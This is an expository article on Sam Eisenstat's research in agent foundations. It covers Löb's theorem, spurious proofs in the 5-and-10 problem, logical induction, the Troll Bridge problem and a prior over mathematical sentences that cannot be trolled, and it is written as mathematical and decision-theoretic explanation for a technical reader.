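# Sam Eisenstat's work on Löbian reasoning, logical uncertainty and concepts

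## Background: agents that reason by proof, and uncertainty about mathematics

Sam Eisenstat is a mathematician who works on the theory of how agents reason and act. At the University of Waterloo he took pure mathematics and did research in logic, and he later worked at Google on ways to build deep learning models automatically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, hired him in 2017 and announced the appointment on 31 March (MIRI, 2017). He had already worked with the institute from outside, and MIRI listed three earlier pieces by him, including "A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals". His present affiliation is uncertain. MIRI (2024) reported that its Agent Foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at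 the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. *Factored space models* (2024), a paper from that December by Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, including Eisenstat, still lists him at MIRI, but it also lists Garrabrant there, who had left by then.

Eisenstat's work includes an argument about provability that became the Troll Bridge decision problem, a prior over mathematical sentences that limits how far true theorems can shift its probabilities, and condensation, which his colleague Abram Demski describes in *Condensation* as a model of concept-formation. Much of this work appeared in short forum posts and comments, or in write-ups by colleagues, chiefly Demski. The first two results build on earlier work by others, namely Löb's theorem, which has awkward consequences for agents that act on proofs, and the theory of logical uncertainty.

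### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so a theory about numbers can also express claims about proofs, including proofs in PA itself. Write □S for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "PA proves S". Löb's theorem then reads:

If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □S → S (if S is provable in PA, then S is true) only when it can prove S itself. This is surprising because □S → S seems to express only modest confidence in PA's proofs, and one might expect PA to prove it for every S.

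The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* traces the theorem to a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952, whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered in 1955 that it is. His proof resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to establish that Santa Claus exists. Löb's version replaces truth, which PA cannot define, with provability, which it can. The proof needs three facts about □:

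- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- PA proves □X → □□X.

Suppose that PA proves □S → S. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C that PA proves equivalent to "□C → S".

1. PA proves C → (□C → S), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By the first two facts, PA proves □C → (□□C → □S).
3. By the third fact, PA proves □C → □□C, and therefore □C → □S.
4. Together with the supposition □S → S, this gives □C → S.
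5. But □C → S is equivalent to C, so PA proves C. By the first fact it also proves □C, and step 4 then yields S.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency, follows directly from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction. "PA is consistent" means that □⊥ is false, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥, making it inconsistent.

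The best-known consequence for research on artificial agents is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named in 2013. Suppose an agent that reasons in PA wants to build a successor that also reasons in PA and acts only on what it proves. To approve the successor on general grounds, the agent would have to prove □S → S for every relevant S, meaning that if the successor proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if it can already prove each S itself, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If the agent adds the axiom "PA is sound", it can approve successors that use PA, but still not successors that use the same stronger theory it now uses.

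In the Löbian obstacle, an agent cannot prove that another reasoner is reliable. Eisenstat's results concern a different consequence of Löb's theorem, in which an agent proves too much about its own actions.

### The 5-and-10 problem

A proof-based agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take this action, I get this utility" and takes the action with the highest proved utility. The agent is a deterministic program, so one can reason about it in Peano arithmetic (PA), as with any other program. The setting suits theoretical work because the agent and its environment are both exactly specified as code, and a proof about one can use the other's source code.

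The simplest test offers the agent a choice between 5 dollars and 10 dollars. Let *act* be the amount that the agent's program returns and *payoff* the money it receives. By the rules of the game, the payoff equals the amount taken. The agent should take 10, and a person would not think twice. Consider, however, the sentence

S: if *act* = 10, then *payoff* = 0.

The argument assumes that the agent has already proved from the rules that taking 5 yields 5. The agent then looks for a proof about taking 10 and bases its choice on the first one it finds. The argument also assumes that the search reaches any proof of S before the proof that taking 10 yields 10, and that PA can verify that the program searches in this order.

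1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
2. If the agent takes 5, then "*act* = 10" is false. A conditional with a false first half is true, so S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use nothing beyond the agent's code and elementary logic, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent accordingly finds a proof that taking 10 yields nothing, and takes 5. PA has made no error here. S is true, but only because the agent does not take 10, and for the same reason "taking 10 yields a million" is true as well. A valid proof of this kind, which shows an action to be bad and holds only because the agent does not take it, is a spurious proof. (A practical search has a length limit, so □S must mean that S has a proof within the limit. A bounded version of Löb's theorem covers that case when the limit is large enough.)

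The game has two stable outcomes, and the order of the proof search determines which one occurs. If the agent instead finds the straightforward proof first, it takes 10 and receives 10. S is then false, and a sound theory has no proof of it. One participant in the forum discussion *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* imagines an agent that checks an enormous list of candidate proofs one at a time. The participant expects this agent to find the right proof first in a case this simple, but thinks a spurious proof is more likely to come first as the environment grows more complicated. This is a plausible guess, not a theorem, but the definition of a proof-based agent doesn't rule it out.

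Some readers distrust the Löbian step. In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, one objects that it differs from the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. In the Löbian step, the proof of S makes S true because the agent will act on the proof. This description is correct, but it doesn't reveal a gap in the argument, because whether the agent would act on such a proof is a fact about its code, and PA can check facts about code. The remedy is therefore to change the code. Another participant draws the relevant distinction between proving that the agent takes 5 and the agent actually taking 5, since a program may respond to the proof by doing something else.

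The chicken rule uses this gap. Before comparing payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. The argument above goes differently if the agent checks 10 first.

1. Suppose PA proves S. PA also proves from the rules that taking 10 yields 10. The payoff cannot be both 0 and 10, so PA proves that the agent does not take 10.
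2. The agent finds this proof, and the chicken rule makes it take 10.
3. The payoff is then 10, so S is false.

PA can now prove □S → not-S, but Löb's theorem requires □S → S, so the spurious proof fails. If PA did prove S, it would also prove □S and hence not-S, so PA cannot prove S if it is consistent. By similar reasoning, it cannot prove that the agent avoids 5. The agent therefore doesn't trigger the chicken rule. It finds the ordinary proofs that 5 yields 5 and 10 yields 10, and takes 10.

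The rule works only if the agent searches further for proofs about its own action than for proofs about payoffs, because Step 1 combines two proofs into a third that the agent also has to find. A contributor to *But how do you avoid proving with certainty that p=1/2?* points out that the rule originated in a deductively closed setting, where every consequence of proved sentences is also proved. A theorem prover that misses some proofs might act on a consequence of "I do not take 10" without ever proving that sentence, so the rule would not fire. The guarantee also depends on PA being consistent. An inconsistent PA proves every sentence, including "the agent does not take 10", and the agent would then take 10 regardless of the payoffs. This does no harm in this game, but it does in Troll Bridge.

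### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

A proof-based agent also has no basis for a decision when it can't find a proof. Most decisions depend on facts that nobody has time to prove, so an agent needs something weaker than proof, such as a probability. Standard probability theory does not provide one. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a digit of π so far out that no one can compute it. Most people would assign a chance of about one in ten to each possible value, although nothing about the digit is random. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic settles but the reasoner has not worked out.

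Uncertainty about mathematics conflicts with standard probability theory, which requires that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. Suppose a certain distant digit of π is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies "this digit is a 7", as it implies every other theorem, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of the problem at least to I. J. Good in 1950. The traditional defence of the probability axioms is that a reasoner who violates them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This defence has the same defect, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner does not know can construct such a set. Only a reasoner who knew all of mathematics would be safe.

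*Logical Induction* uses the same betting test with a weaker bookmaker. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to a public list of proved sentences, the reasoner publishes new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day *n* is bounded by a polynomial in *n*.

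Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose the theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent 4.50 dollars, all of which it could still lose as far as the public list shows. From day 10 on, every share is worth a dollar and has cost 50 cents. The trader is 5 dollars ahead on day 10 and 50 dollars ahead on day 100, and its profit keeps growing as long as the price stays at 50 cents. A trader exploits the market when its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded, across all assignments of truth values that the listed theorems do not yet exclude by simple Boolean reasoning. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets it.

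Traders can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but proves neither X nor Y, and the market sells X at 20 cents and Y at 30. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total. Once "X or Y" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, because at least one of the two sentences must be true. If opportunities like this recurred forever, a trader could exploit the market, so a logical inductor has to make its prices for X and Y reflect the logical relation between them.

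The criterion can be met even for sentences that refer to their own prices. One such sentence is equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy, but at 50 cents or above it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single large one and each day finds prices at which the combined trader makes almost nothing, so no individual trader can exploit the market.

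This criterion implies that the prices converge to a consistent probability distribution that gives every theorem probability 1. It also implies that if an efficient program can generate a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor learns to price the *n*th theorem near one dollar by day *n*, even if the theorem prover won't prove it until much later. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. The algorithm has little practical value, because it has what its inventors call "abysmal runtime" and there is no computable bound on how long these properties take to appear.

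*Logical Induction* was written by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. Its acknowledgements thank Eisenstat and twelve other people for "valuable comments and discussions" but do not credit him with a specific result.

One problem that Garrabrant and colleagues leave open is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves that are not modular. Now that the theorem has been proved, the formally correct answer is that every statement would follow, which is useless. A logical inductor may well give sensible answers to such questions before the statement is settled, but nobody has proved that it does, and in the limit it assigns the false supposition probability zero. A deterministic agent that weighs its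 options, as in the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, faces the same problem, because its program returns only one output and the claim that it returns any other is as false as a denial of Fermat's theorem.

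## A Löbian counterexample and the Troll Bridge problem

Eisenstat's work on what would follow if an agent acted differently began with a proposal to use the length of proofs to identify the sensible conclusions.

### The proof-length conjecture

Scott Garrabrant set out the proposal after a MIRI workshop on decision theory. He conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is a real counterfactual consequence of A. The example of Fermat's last theorem fits, because the proof that its falsity implies non-modular elliptic curves is much shorter than the proof that all such curves are modular. The conjecture was informal, because it did not define "real" or "much shorter" or specify a proof system. The workshop's participants looked for counterexamples, found none, and nicknamed the conjecture the "trolljecture".

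Eisenstat then found one. He gave a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which consists of two short programs:

- The payoff rule gives 5 for action 2. For action 1 it gives 10 provided that PA is consistent, and 0 otherwise.
- The agent looks for a PA proof that action 1 yields 10. It returns 1, meaning that it takes action 1, if there is such a proof, and returns 2 if there is none.

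The agent in fact takes action 2 and receives 5. Since PA is consistent, one would expect action 1 to have paid 10. Yet PA proves that action 1 yields 0. Eisenstat's argument runs inside PA:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not receive 0. By the payoff rule, PA is consistent.
2. The agent's code returns 1 only if PA proves "action 1 yields 10", so PA proves this.
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
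4. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10. Being consistent, it does not prove "action 1 yields 0". In other words, adding the supposition from step 1 to PA produces no contradiction.
5. So PA together with that supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this. The supposition therefore contradicts PA, and PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it receives 0.

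PA has no proof, of any length, that action 1 yields something other than 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and receive 0. PA cannot rule out this case because it cannot prove its own consistency. By Garrabrant's conjecture, 0 is therefore the real consequence of action 1. By the same test, PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. Eisenstat thinks both conclusions are wrong. He accepts that one could reasonably be unsure whether action 1 would yield 0 or 10, but finds it surprising that a good notion of counterfactual would make 0 certain.

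Eisenstat traces the error to step 2, which reasons from the action back to the proof search that caused it. This is valid logic, but he calls it "causally backwards". Someone who asks what would happen if a barometer were made to read low would not conclude that a storm must have lowered it. He compares the operation needed here to surgery on a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects. The surgery models an intervention on a variable by cutting the links from its causes and following only its effects. His example shows that logic has no good equivalent yet.

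Eisenstat also gives a bounded version, in which the agent searches only proofs up to length *n*, because one might object that comparing a proof with no proof at all is a degenerate case. PA can now prove that action 1 yields 10, since a proof can trace the agent's computation to show that it returns 2, which makes any claim about action 1 vacuously true. Any such proof must be longer than *n*, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 has a length of order log *n*, so for large *n* the wrong conclusion has a much shorter proof.

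*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports an attempt to save the idea by adding the consistency of PA as an axiom and changing how sentences are scored. A sentence's score is the length of the shortest proof of its negation, divided by the combined length of the shortest proofs of the sentence and its negation. A sentence whose proof is much shorter than its negation's therefore scores near 1. This gives the intuitive answer in Eisenstat's example. If PA is consistent and the agent takes action 1, the payoff rule immediately yields 10, while a proof of 0 has to go through the incompleteness theorem.

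Eisenstat found a counterexample here too, described in a comment under the post for a variant that adds the soundness of PA. Let X be an arithmetical sentence with no short proof or disproof. Action *a* yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action *b* yields 5. The agent takes *a* only if it finds a short proof that *a* yields 10, so it takes *b*. If it takes *a*, it must have found such a proof, and since PA is sound, *a* yields 10. This short argument works even when X is false and *a* would have yielded 0. One commenter still found the inference acceptable and kept the conjecture as the best candidate available, but according to a later note in the post, the revised conjecture also fails.

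### From the counterexample to Troll Bridge

The example became easier to discuss once it had a story, which Demski tells in *Troll Bridge*. There he credits Eisenstat with all of the results and most of the informal observations. He thinks "Tsvi", presumably Eisenstat's colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, came up with the story, but is not sure.

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely is worth +10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent. A proof-based agent proves that crossing would yield −10, by the same kind of reasoning as in Eisenstat's original example, so it does not cross.

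Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. He does not object to the refusal itself, since a proof-based agent cannot prove its own logic consistent and so cannot prove the bridge safe. An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, because it could treat a small chance of inconsistency as a risk worth taking.

Eisenstat's argument also defeats this agent. The agent assigns probability zero to anything that logic refutes. If it assigns probability zero to an action, it takes that action, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it receives −10".

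1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It is certain of S, so as long as crossing has positive probability, its expected utility is −10, which is worse than 0. The agent cannot have crossed for the sake of expected utility, so it must have used the probability-zero clause.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent receives −10. So S is true.
4. PA can follow all of this, so it proves that if S is provable, then S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
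5. The agent is therefore certain of S and does not cross.

The size of the loss hardly matters. Step 2 needs only that an explosion is worse than the stream, so the agent refuses even if the explosion means a loss of only 0.000001. An agent that weighed the risk normally would cross for a gain of 10 unless it put the chance of an explosion above about 99.99999%. This agent's initial estimate of that chance makes no difference, because the proof replaces it with certainty. Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help either. If the agent crosses in a tie, the argument works again with a troll that also blows up the bridge after a tie.

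The order of the assumptions matters. In the write-up of the purely logical version, Demski first supposes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the comments that this step is not valid in general. The probabilistic version starts with the supposition of the proof and discharges the supposition of crossing before using the theorem. The logical version can be repaired in the same way. The explanation of the Löbian step in *Pitfalls with Proofs*, a July 2022 retelling, also needed correcting after a dispute with a reader.

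### Exploration and logical induction

If crossing is safe, an agent might find this out by trying it. Learning agents often explore, taking a random action with some small probability. Demski argues that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule. The agent could take an action whenever it gives that action probability zero, whenever the probability falls below some small threshold, or at random with that small probability, and each rule makes it try actions it doesn't favour. An agent that crosses at random also isn't crossing because it is a good idea, so the corresponding troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses on an exploration round.

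The proof then works much as before. If the agent can prove that crossing is bad and it crosses anyway, it must be exploring or using the probability-zero clause, and the troll blows up the bridge in either case. Experience can make matters worse, because an agent that crosses only when it explores sees the bridge explode every time.

A simple reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can also get stuck refusing to cross, but only if it starts out pessimistic. One that starts by expecting crossing to be good keeps crossing and collecting the reward. Demski therefore does not count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, in which the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

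He claims that an agent that uses a logical inductor and sometimes explores may cross for a long time, collecting +10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this claim, but Demski had already published a proof sketch for a closely related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). There he attributes the ideas mainly to Eisenstat and the oversimplifications to himself.

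In the sketch, refusing pays 5, crossing safely pays 10 and an explosion pays 0. On round *n* the agent chooses a policy using an early state of its logical inductor, from stage *f(n)*. Suppose that by this stage the inductor's list of theorems includes "crossing on round *n* pays 0". Once *n* is large enough, the inductor's prices nearly agree with listed theorems of this kind, so the agent chooses a policy of refusing. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, and crossing then pays 0. So if a proof of the sentence is listed, the sentence is true, and by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable. A slower-growing *f* only delays the result, because *f(n)* eventually reaches the stage at which the proof appears.

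Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth were determined to cross. Demski replied that such a trader would lose its influence at once if prices jumped to 100% as soon as a theorem was proved. He conceded that a logical inductor whose prices rise quickly rather than immediately might avoid the problem, and that the question needed more careful work.

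### A market that can ignore a proof

*Passing Troll Bridge*, a forum post from February 2018, follows up on Christiano's question. It concludes that the version with jumping prices probably does end up refusing to cross. For the standard algorithm, it finds an unexpected loophole that seems to lead to the same failure.

The loophole is in the traders' budgets. The standard algorithm scales down a trader's bets so that the trader cannot lose more than its budget. Once a sentence is on the list of theorems, however, a bet on it cannot lose in any world consistent with the list, so the algorithm does not scale the bet down. A trader with little money can then order an enormous number of shares and outweigh all the other traders, including Christiano's rich trader. Proving a sentence therefore guarantees belief in it, and that belief determines the action, as the Löbian argument requires.

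The proposed solution limits the number of shares a trader can buy or sell, in proportion to its wealth. The designer then adds a rich trader, the "enforcer", to keep the agent crossing. In this version, crossing safely is worth 1, an explosion 0 and refusing 0.5. The enforcer buys shares in the success of crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and it commits its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, the expected value of crossing stays above 0.5 and the agent crosses. To push the price down, other traders must sell the enforcer shares at about 51 cents each, and those shares pay a dollar on every ordinary round. Since exploration is rare, the sellers should lose money on average and the enforcer should grow richer. Even a proof that crossing is bad would not make the agent refuse, so the Löbian argument fails and no such proof appears.

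The inventor acknowledges weak points in the construction. It relies on an unproved claim that a rich player with favourable odds will very probably never fall behind a poorer opponent, and on a theorem prover that does not report explosions sooner than safe crossings. The modified market is also not strictly a logical inductor, because an efficient trader can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, every theorem in the original paper on logical induction still holds for it. The inventor calls it a "horribly hacky solution" and expects a real solution not to need exploration.

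Demski raised a deeper difficulty in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021). A reasoner can pass Troll Bridge if its beliefs follow logic somewhat loosely. But such a reasoner misses easy profits from betting on proved sentences, and every ordinary standard for good beliefs favours following logic more closely. Making an exception only for Troll Bridge therefore needs a separate justification.

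### Is refusing a mistake?

Armstrong also objected that the argument depends heavily on the agent's code. The proof fails if the last line of the proof-based agent makes it cross by default. Demski answered that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, and that the troll can be changed so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent reaches its default. The new agent no longer reasons as if it controlled the consistency of PA, but it still rejects crossing by a circular argument, though Demski had not checked this variant in detail. His reply makes Troll Bridge a method for building a troll to match a given decision theory, with "a dumb reason" meaning one that the theory's own supporters would call dumb.

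Another commenter doubted that the proof applies to agents with logical uncertainty, since they can cross on a favourable estimate without proving anything. Demski argued that even an uncertain agent becomes certain of a statement once it finds a proof of it. The commenter later added that step 2 of the probabilistic argument assumes that the agent knows every theorem, whereas a limited agent may cross because it has not seen the proof. If "provable" means "provable within the agent's search", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies.

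Demski agreed with this reading and appealed to a bounded form of the theorem, but admitted that it needs extra assumptions and that a limited search might miss the crucial proof. The bounded theorem does work in a related problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two copies with a limited proof search cooperate once the limit is large enough. This makes Demski's answer plausible for agents that search far enough and trust the proofs they find, but it doesn't establish the result for every limited agent.

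The most basic objection is that the agent may be right. One commenter restated the proof-based agent's reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge explodes. Demski replied with the example of a chess player who rejects a good move because of what it would suggest about the player. The player sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and so concludes that the move is a mistake.

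After further discussion, Demski conceded that a move that looks foolish can be fair evidence of more foolish moves to come. He still objected to an agent that considers a move foolish only because it expects to play badly afterwards, and expects to play badly only because the move is foolish. He also allowed that the proof-based agent might belong with the sane cases, since it never takes an unproved risk unless something has gone wrong. This defense doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk, so the argument rests mainly on that version. Defenders of proof-based agents can still answer the purely logical version by maintaining that the agent controls whether PA is consistent, and Demski accepts that his case against their theory depends almost entirely on this point.

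Other commenters suggested that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or erase its conclusions afterwards. Demski doubts this can work, because the proof is short and an agent that stops early enough to miss it may not have had time to form sensible beliefs about anything else.

### Consequences for theories of counterfactuals

Proof-based agents need the chicken rule, or something like it, to avoid spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem, but every version of Troll Bridge in Demski's post exploits some form of the rule. Dropping it would bring back the spurious proofs, a much more common problem than Troll Bridge. Demski thinks Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

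Demski also uses the problem to test evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what an agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action. In the standard objection to this theory, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent seems to have to refuse to smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. He has come to regard Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because in it the agent refuses to cross on the grounds that crossing would be evidence of a fault in its own reasoning.

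According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat himself presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in the broad sense of any theory that keeps counterfactuals separate from ordinary conditional beliefs. He thought counterfactuals could be subjective, as probabilities are, and constrained only by a few coherence rules, so there was no need to find the one correct rule for them. An agent could then prove that crossing implies an explosion and still hold that crossing would turn out well, which blocks the Löbian argument. Demski countered with a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski reports that Eisenstat eventually accepted this argument.

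Demski's proposal tries to satisfy both demands. Counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in every real situation but may differ inside a hypothetical one. Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing are both +10. Under the hypothesis that PA proves crossing is bad, its conditional expectation falls but its counterfactual one need not. The agent would then still cross for an acceptable reason, and the result would be safe. The step from "provable" to "true" therefore fails, and PA never proves that crossing is bad. As a result, the two expectations never differ in reality, and nobody can exploit the agent. Demski had not built a concrete theory with this property when he wrote.

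*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats Troll Bridge as a weakness that an adversary could exploit in a highly capable AI system. It describes a similar solution, in which the agent prevents such a proof from existing by committing to defy it. *Counterfactual Induction* returns to Garrabrant's original idea and builds proof lengths into a variant of logical induction. The variant gives definite answers about impossible situations, but its values do not behave like probabilities, because the value that one of several mutually exclusive events happens can be less than the sum of the events' separate values. These answers do not resolve Eisenstat's objection that short proofs can favour the wrong answer.

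The direct influence is harder to find in recent work. *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?*, a forum post of March 2026, links to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes up the same underlying question but starts from Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence. Its agents predict their own actions along with their observations, so they reason in line with evidential decision theory. Eisenstat's argument applies only to agents that a proof can convince, so whether a troll could stop them from crossing the bridge depends on how far their predictions defer to proofs.

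## A prior over mathematics that true theorems cannot manipulate

An agent that is uncertain about mathematics learns theorems one at a time, and each theorem can change its confidence in sentences that nobody has settled yet. A Bayesian agent updates by conditioning, which means it discards every possibility in which the new theorem is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Demski favoured this method because he wanted an agent to respond to a proof in a way that its past self would endorse. But by May 2016 he had shown in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses the order of the theorems can push such an agent's belief in an undecided sentence up and down without limit, without saying anything false. Demski calls an agent with this weakness trollable, a term unrelated to Troll Bridge.

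### How true theorems can mislead

The simplest version of the proof, due mainly to Garrabrant, assumes that a program can compute the agent's probabilities, that these obey Boolean logic, and that no theorem of PA has probability zero. Let φ be a sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose every theorem had a probability above ½ given φ. Every sentence that PA refutes would then have a probability below ½ given φ, because its negation is a theorem. A program could tell theorems from refutable sentences by comparing these probabilities with ½. Computability theory shows that no program that always halts can do this, so some theorem B has a probability of at most ½ given φ.
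2. The troll announces "φ implies B", which is a theorem because B is.
3. The announcement excludes the possibilities in which φ is true and B is false. These make up at least half of φ's probability. It excludes none of the possibilities in which φ is false.
4. The odds of φ therefore fall by at least half.

The updated agent still satisfies the assumptions, so the troll can repeat the trick with a new B. If φ starts at probability 1/2 and each step exactly halves its odds, its probability falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. The troll can raise it again by doing the same to not-φ.

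Demski compares this to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that conclusion implausible may come to doubt the axiom.

Demski's own proposal was for the agent to update on "PA proves B" instead of on B. This agent trusts PA's proofs, so it accepts □X → X for every X, which PA itself cannot do. It is still trollable, under somewhat narrower conditions. A troll can lower the probability that φ is consistent with PA, and since the agent trusts PA, φ cannot be more probable than that, so φ's probability falls too. This works if the agent gives some probability to PA refuting φ. If it gives some probability to PA proving φ, the troll can use the reverse method to raise φ's probability. Some undecidable sentences meet both conditions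 forever, so a troll can repeatedly drive their probabilities close to 0 and close to 1.

The troll can also make the agent arbitrarily wrong about a sentence that PA will eventually settle, so the problem matters even if beliefs about undecidable sentences matter little. Demski worried less about a hostile outsider than about agents that mislead themselves through the order in which they look for proofs.

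### Eisenstat's construction

In a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested to Demski that the agent goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. A person who sees mostly red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone picks them at random or by colour. Demski did not know how to model this for proofs. Eisenstat found a simple way. Demski published it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, taking major parts of the text from Eisenstat's notes.

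The construction starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive weight. The agent imagines drawing sentences at random from μ forever. It rejects any sentence that is propositionally inconsistent with those it has already kept, meaning that a contradiction follows by Boolean algebra alone. The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that the agent ever keeps it.

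Demski had already devised this way of sampling sentences. Eisenstat's new idea was to read the sequence as the order in which the agent receives truths from nature or a theorem prover. When the *n*th truth is φ, the agent updates on "sentence *n* was φ", which carries more information than φ alone. The extra information is essential because the prior satisfies the assumptions of Garrabrant's proof, so an agent that used this prior but updated only on the theorems themselves would be trollable.

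The bounds follow from what might come next. Suppose the announcements so far imply neither φ nor not-φ by Boolean logic.

1. The next draw may be φ. Its chance is at least μ(φ), since rejecting inconsistent sentences can only increase the share of those that remain. So the probability of φ is at least μ(φ).
2. The next draw may also be not-φ, with a chance of at least μ(¬φ), and φ could then never appear. So the probability of φ is at most 1 − μ(¬φ).

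Neither step depends on which theorems the agent has seen or in what order. Announcing "φ implies B" can still lower the probability of φ, because a later draw of not-B would now exclude φ. But no number of such announcements removes the chance that φ is drawn next.

As an illustration, let μ give 0.2 each to *a*, not-*a*, *b*, not-*b* and "*a* implies *b*", and leave out all other sentences. The probability of *b* after the first draw is as follows, ignoring repeated draws:

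- After *b* it is 1, and after not-*b* it is 0.
- After *a* it is 2/3. The next new sentence is equally likely to be *b*, not-*b* or "*a* implies *b*", and *b* follows from the first and the last.
- After not-*a* it is 1/2. "*a* implies *b*" is now automatically true and adds nothing, so only *b* and not-*b* matter.
- After "*a* implies *b*" it is 5/8. The next new sentence is equally likely to be *a*, not-*a*, *b* or not-*b*, which would make the probability of *b* 1, 1/2, 1 or 0.

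The five first draws are equally likely, so the probability of *b* starts at the average of these values, 67/120 or about 0.56. If the first announcement is "*a* implies *b*", it rises to 0.625. It then goes to 1 if *a* follows, or to 0.5 if not-*a* follows. Announcing not-*a* first and then "*a* implies *b*" also leads to 0.5. Until the announcements decide *b*, its probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8.

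### Convergence and computation

The agent's beliefs also converge, even about sentences that no announcement ever decides. For any such sentence φ and any small margin ε, some finite set of sentences carries so much of μ's weight that the imagined draws will almost certainly settle φ before they include anything outside the set. A finite set allows only finitely many combinations of truth values, so at some point the announcements have excluded every combination they will ever exclude. Later announcements can affect φ only through sentences outside the set, which the draws almost never reach before settling φ, so the probability of φ moves by less than ε from then on.

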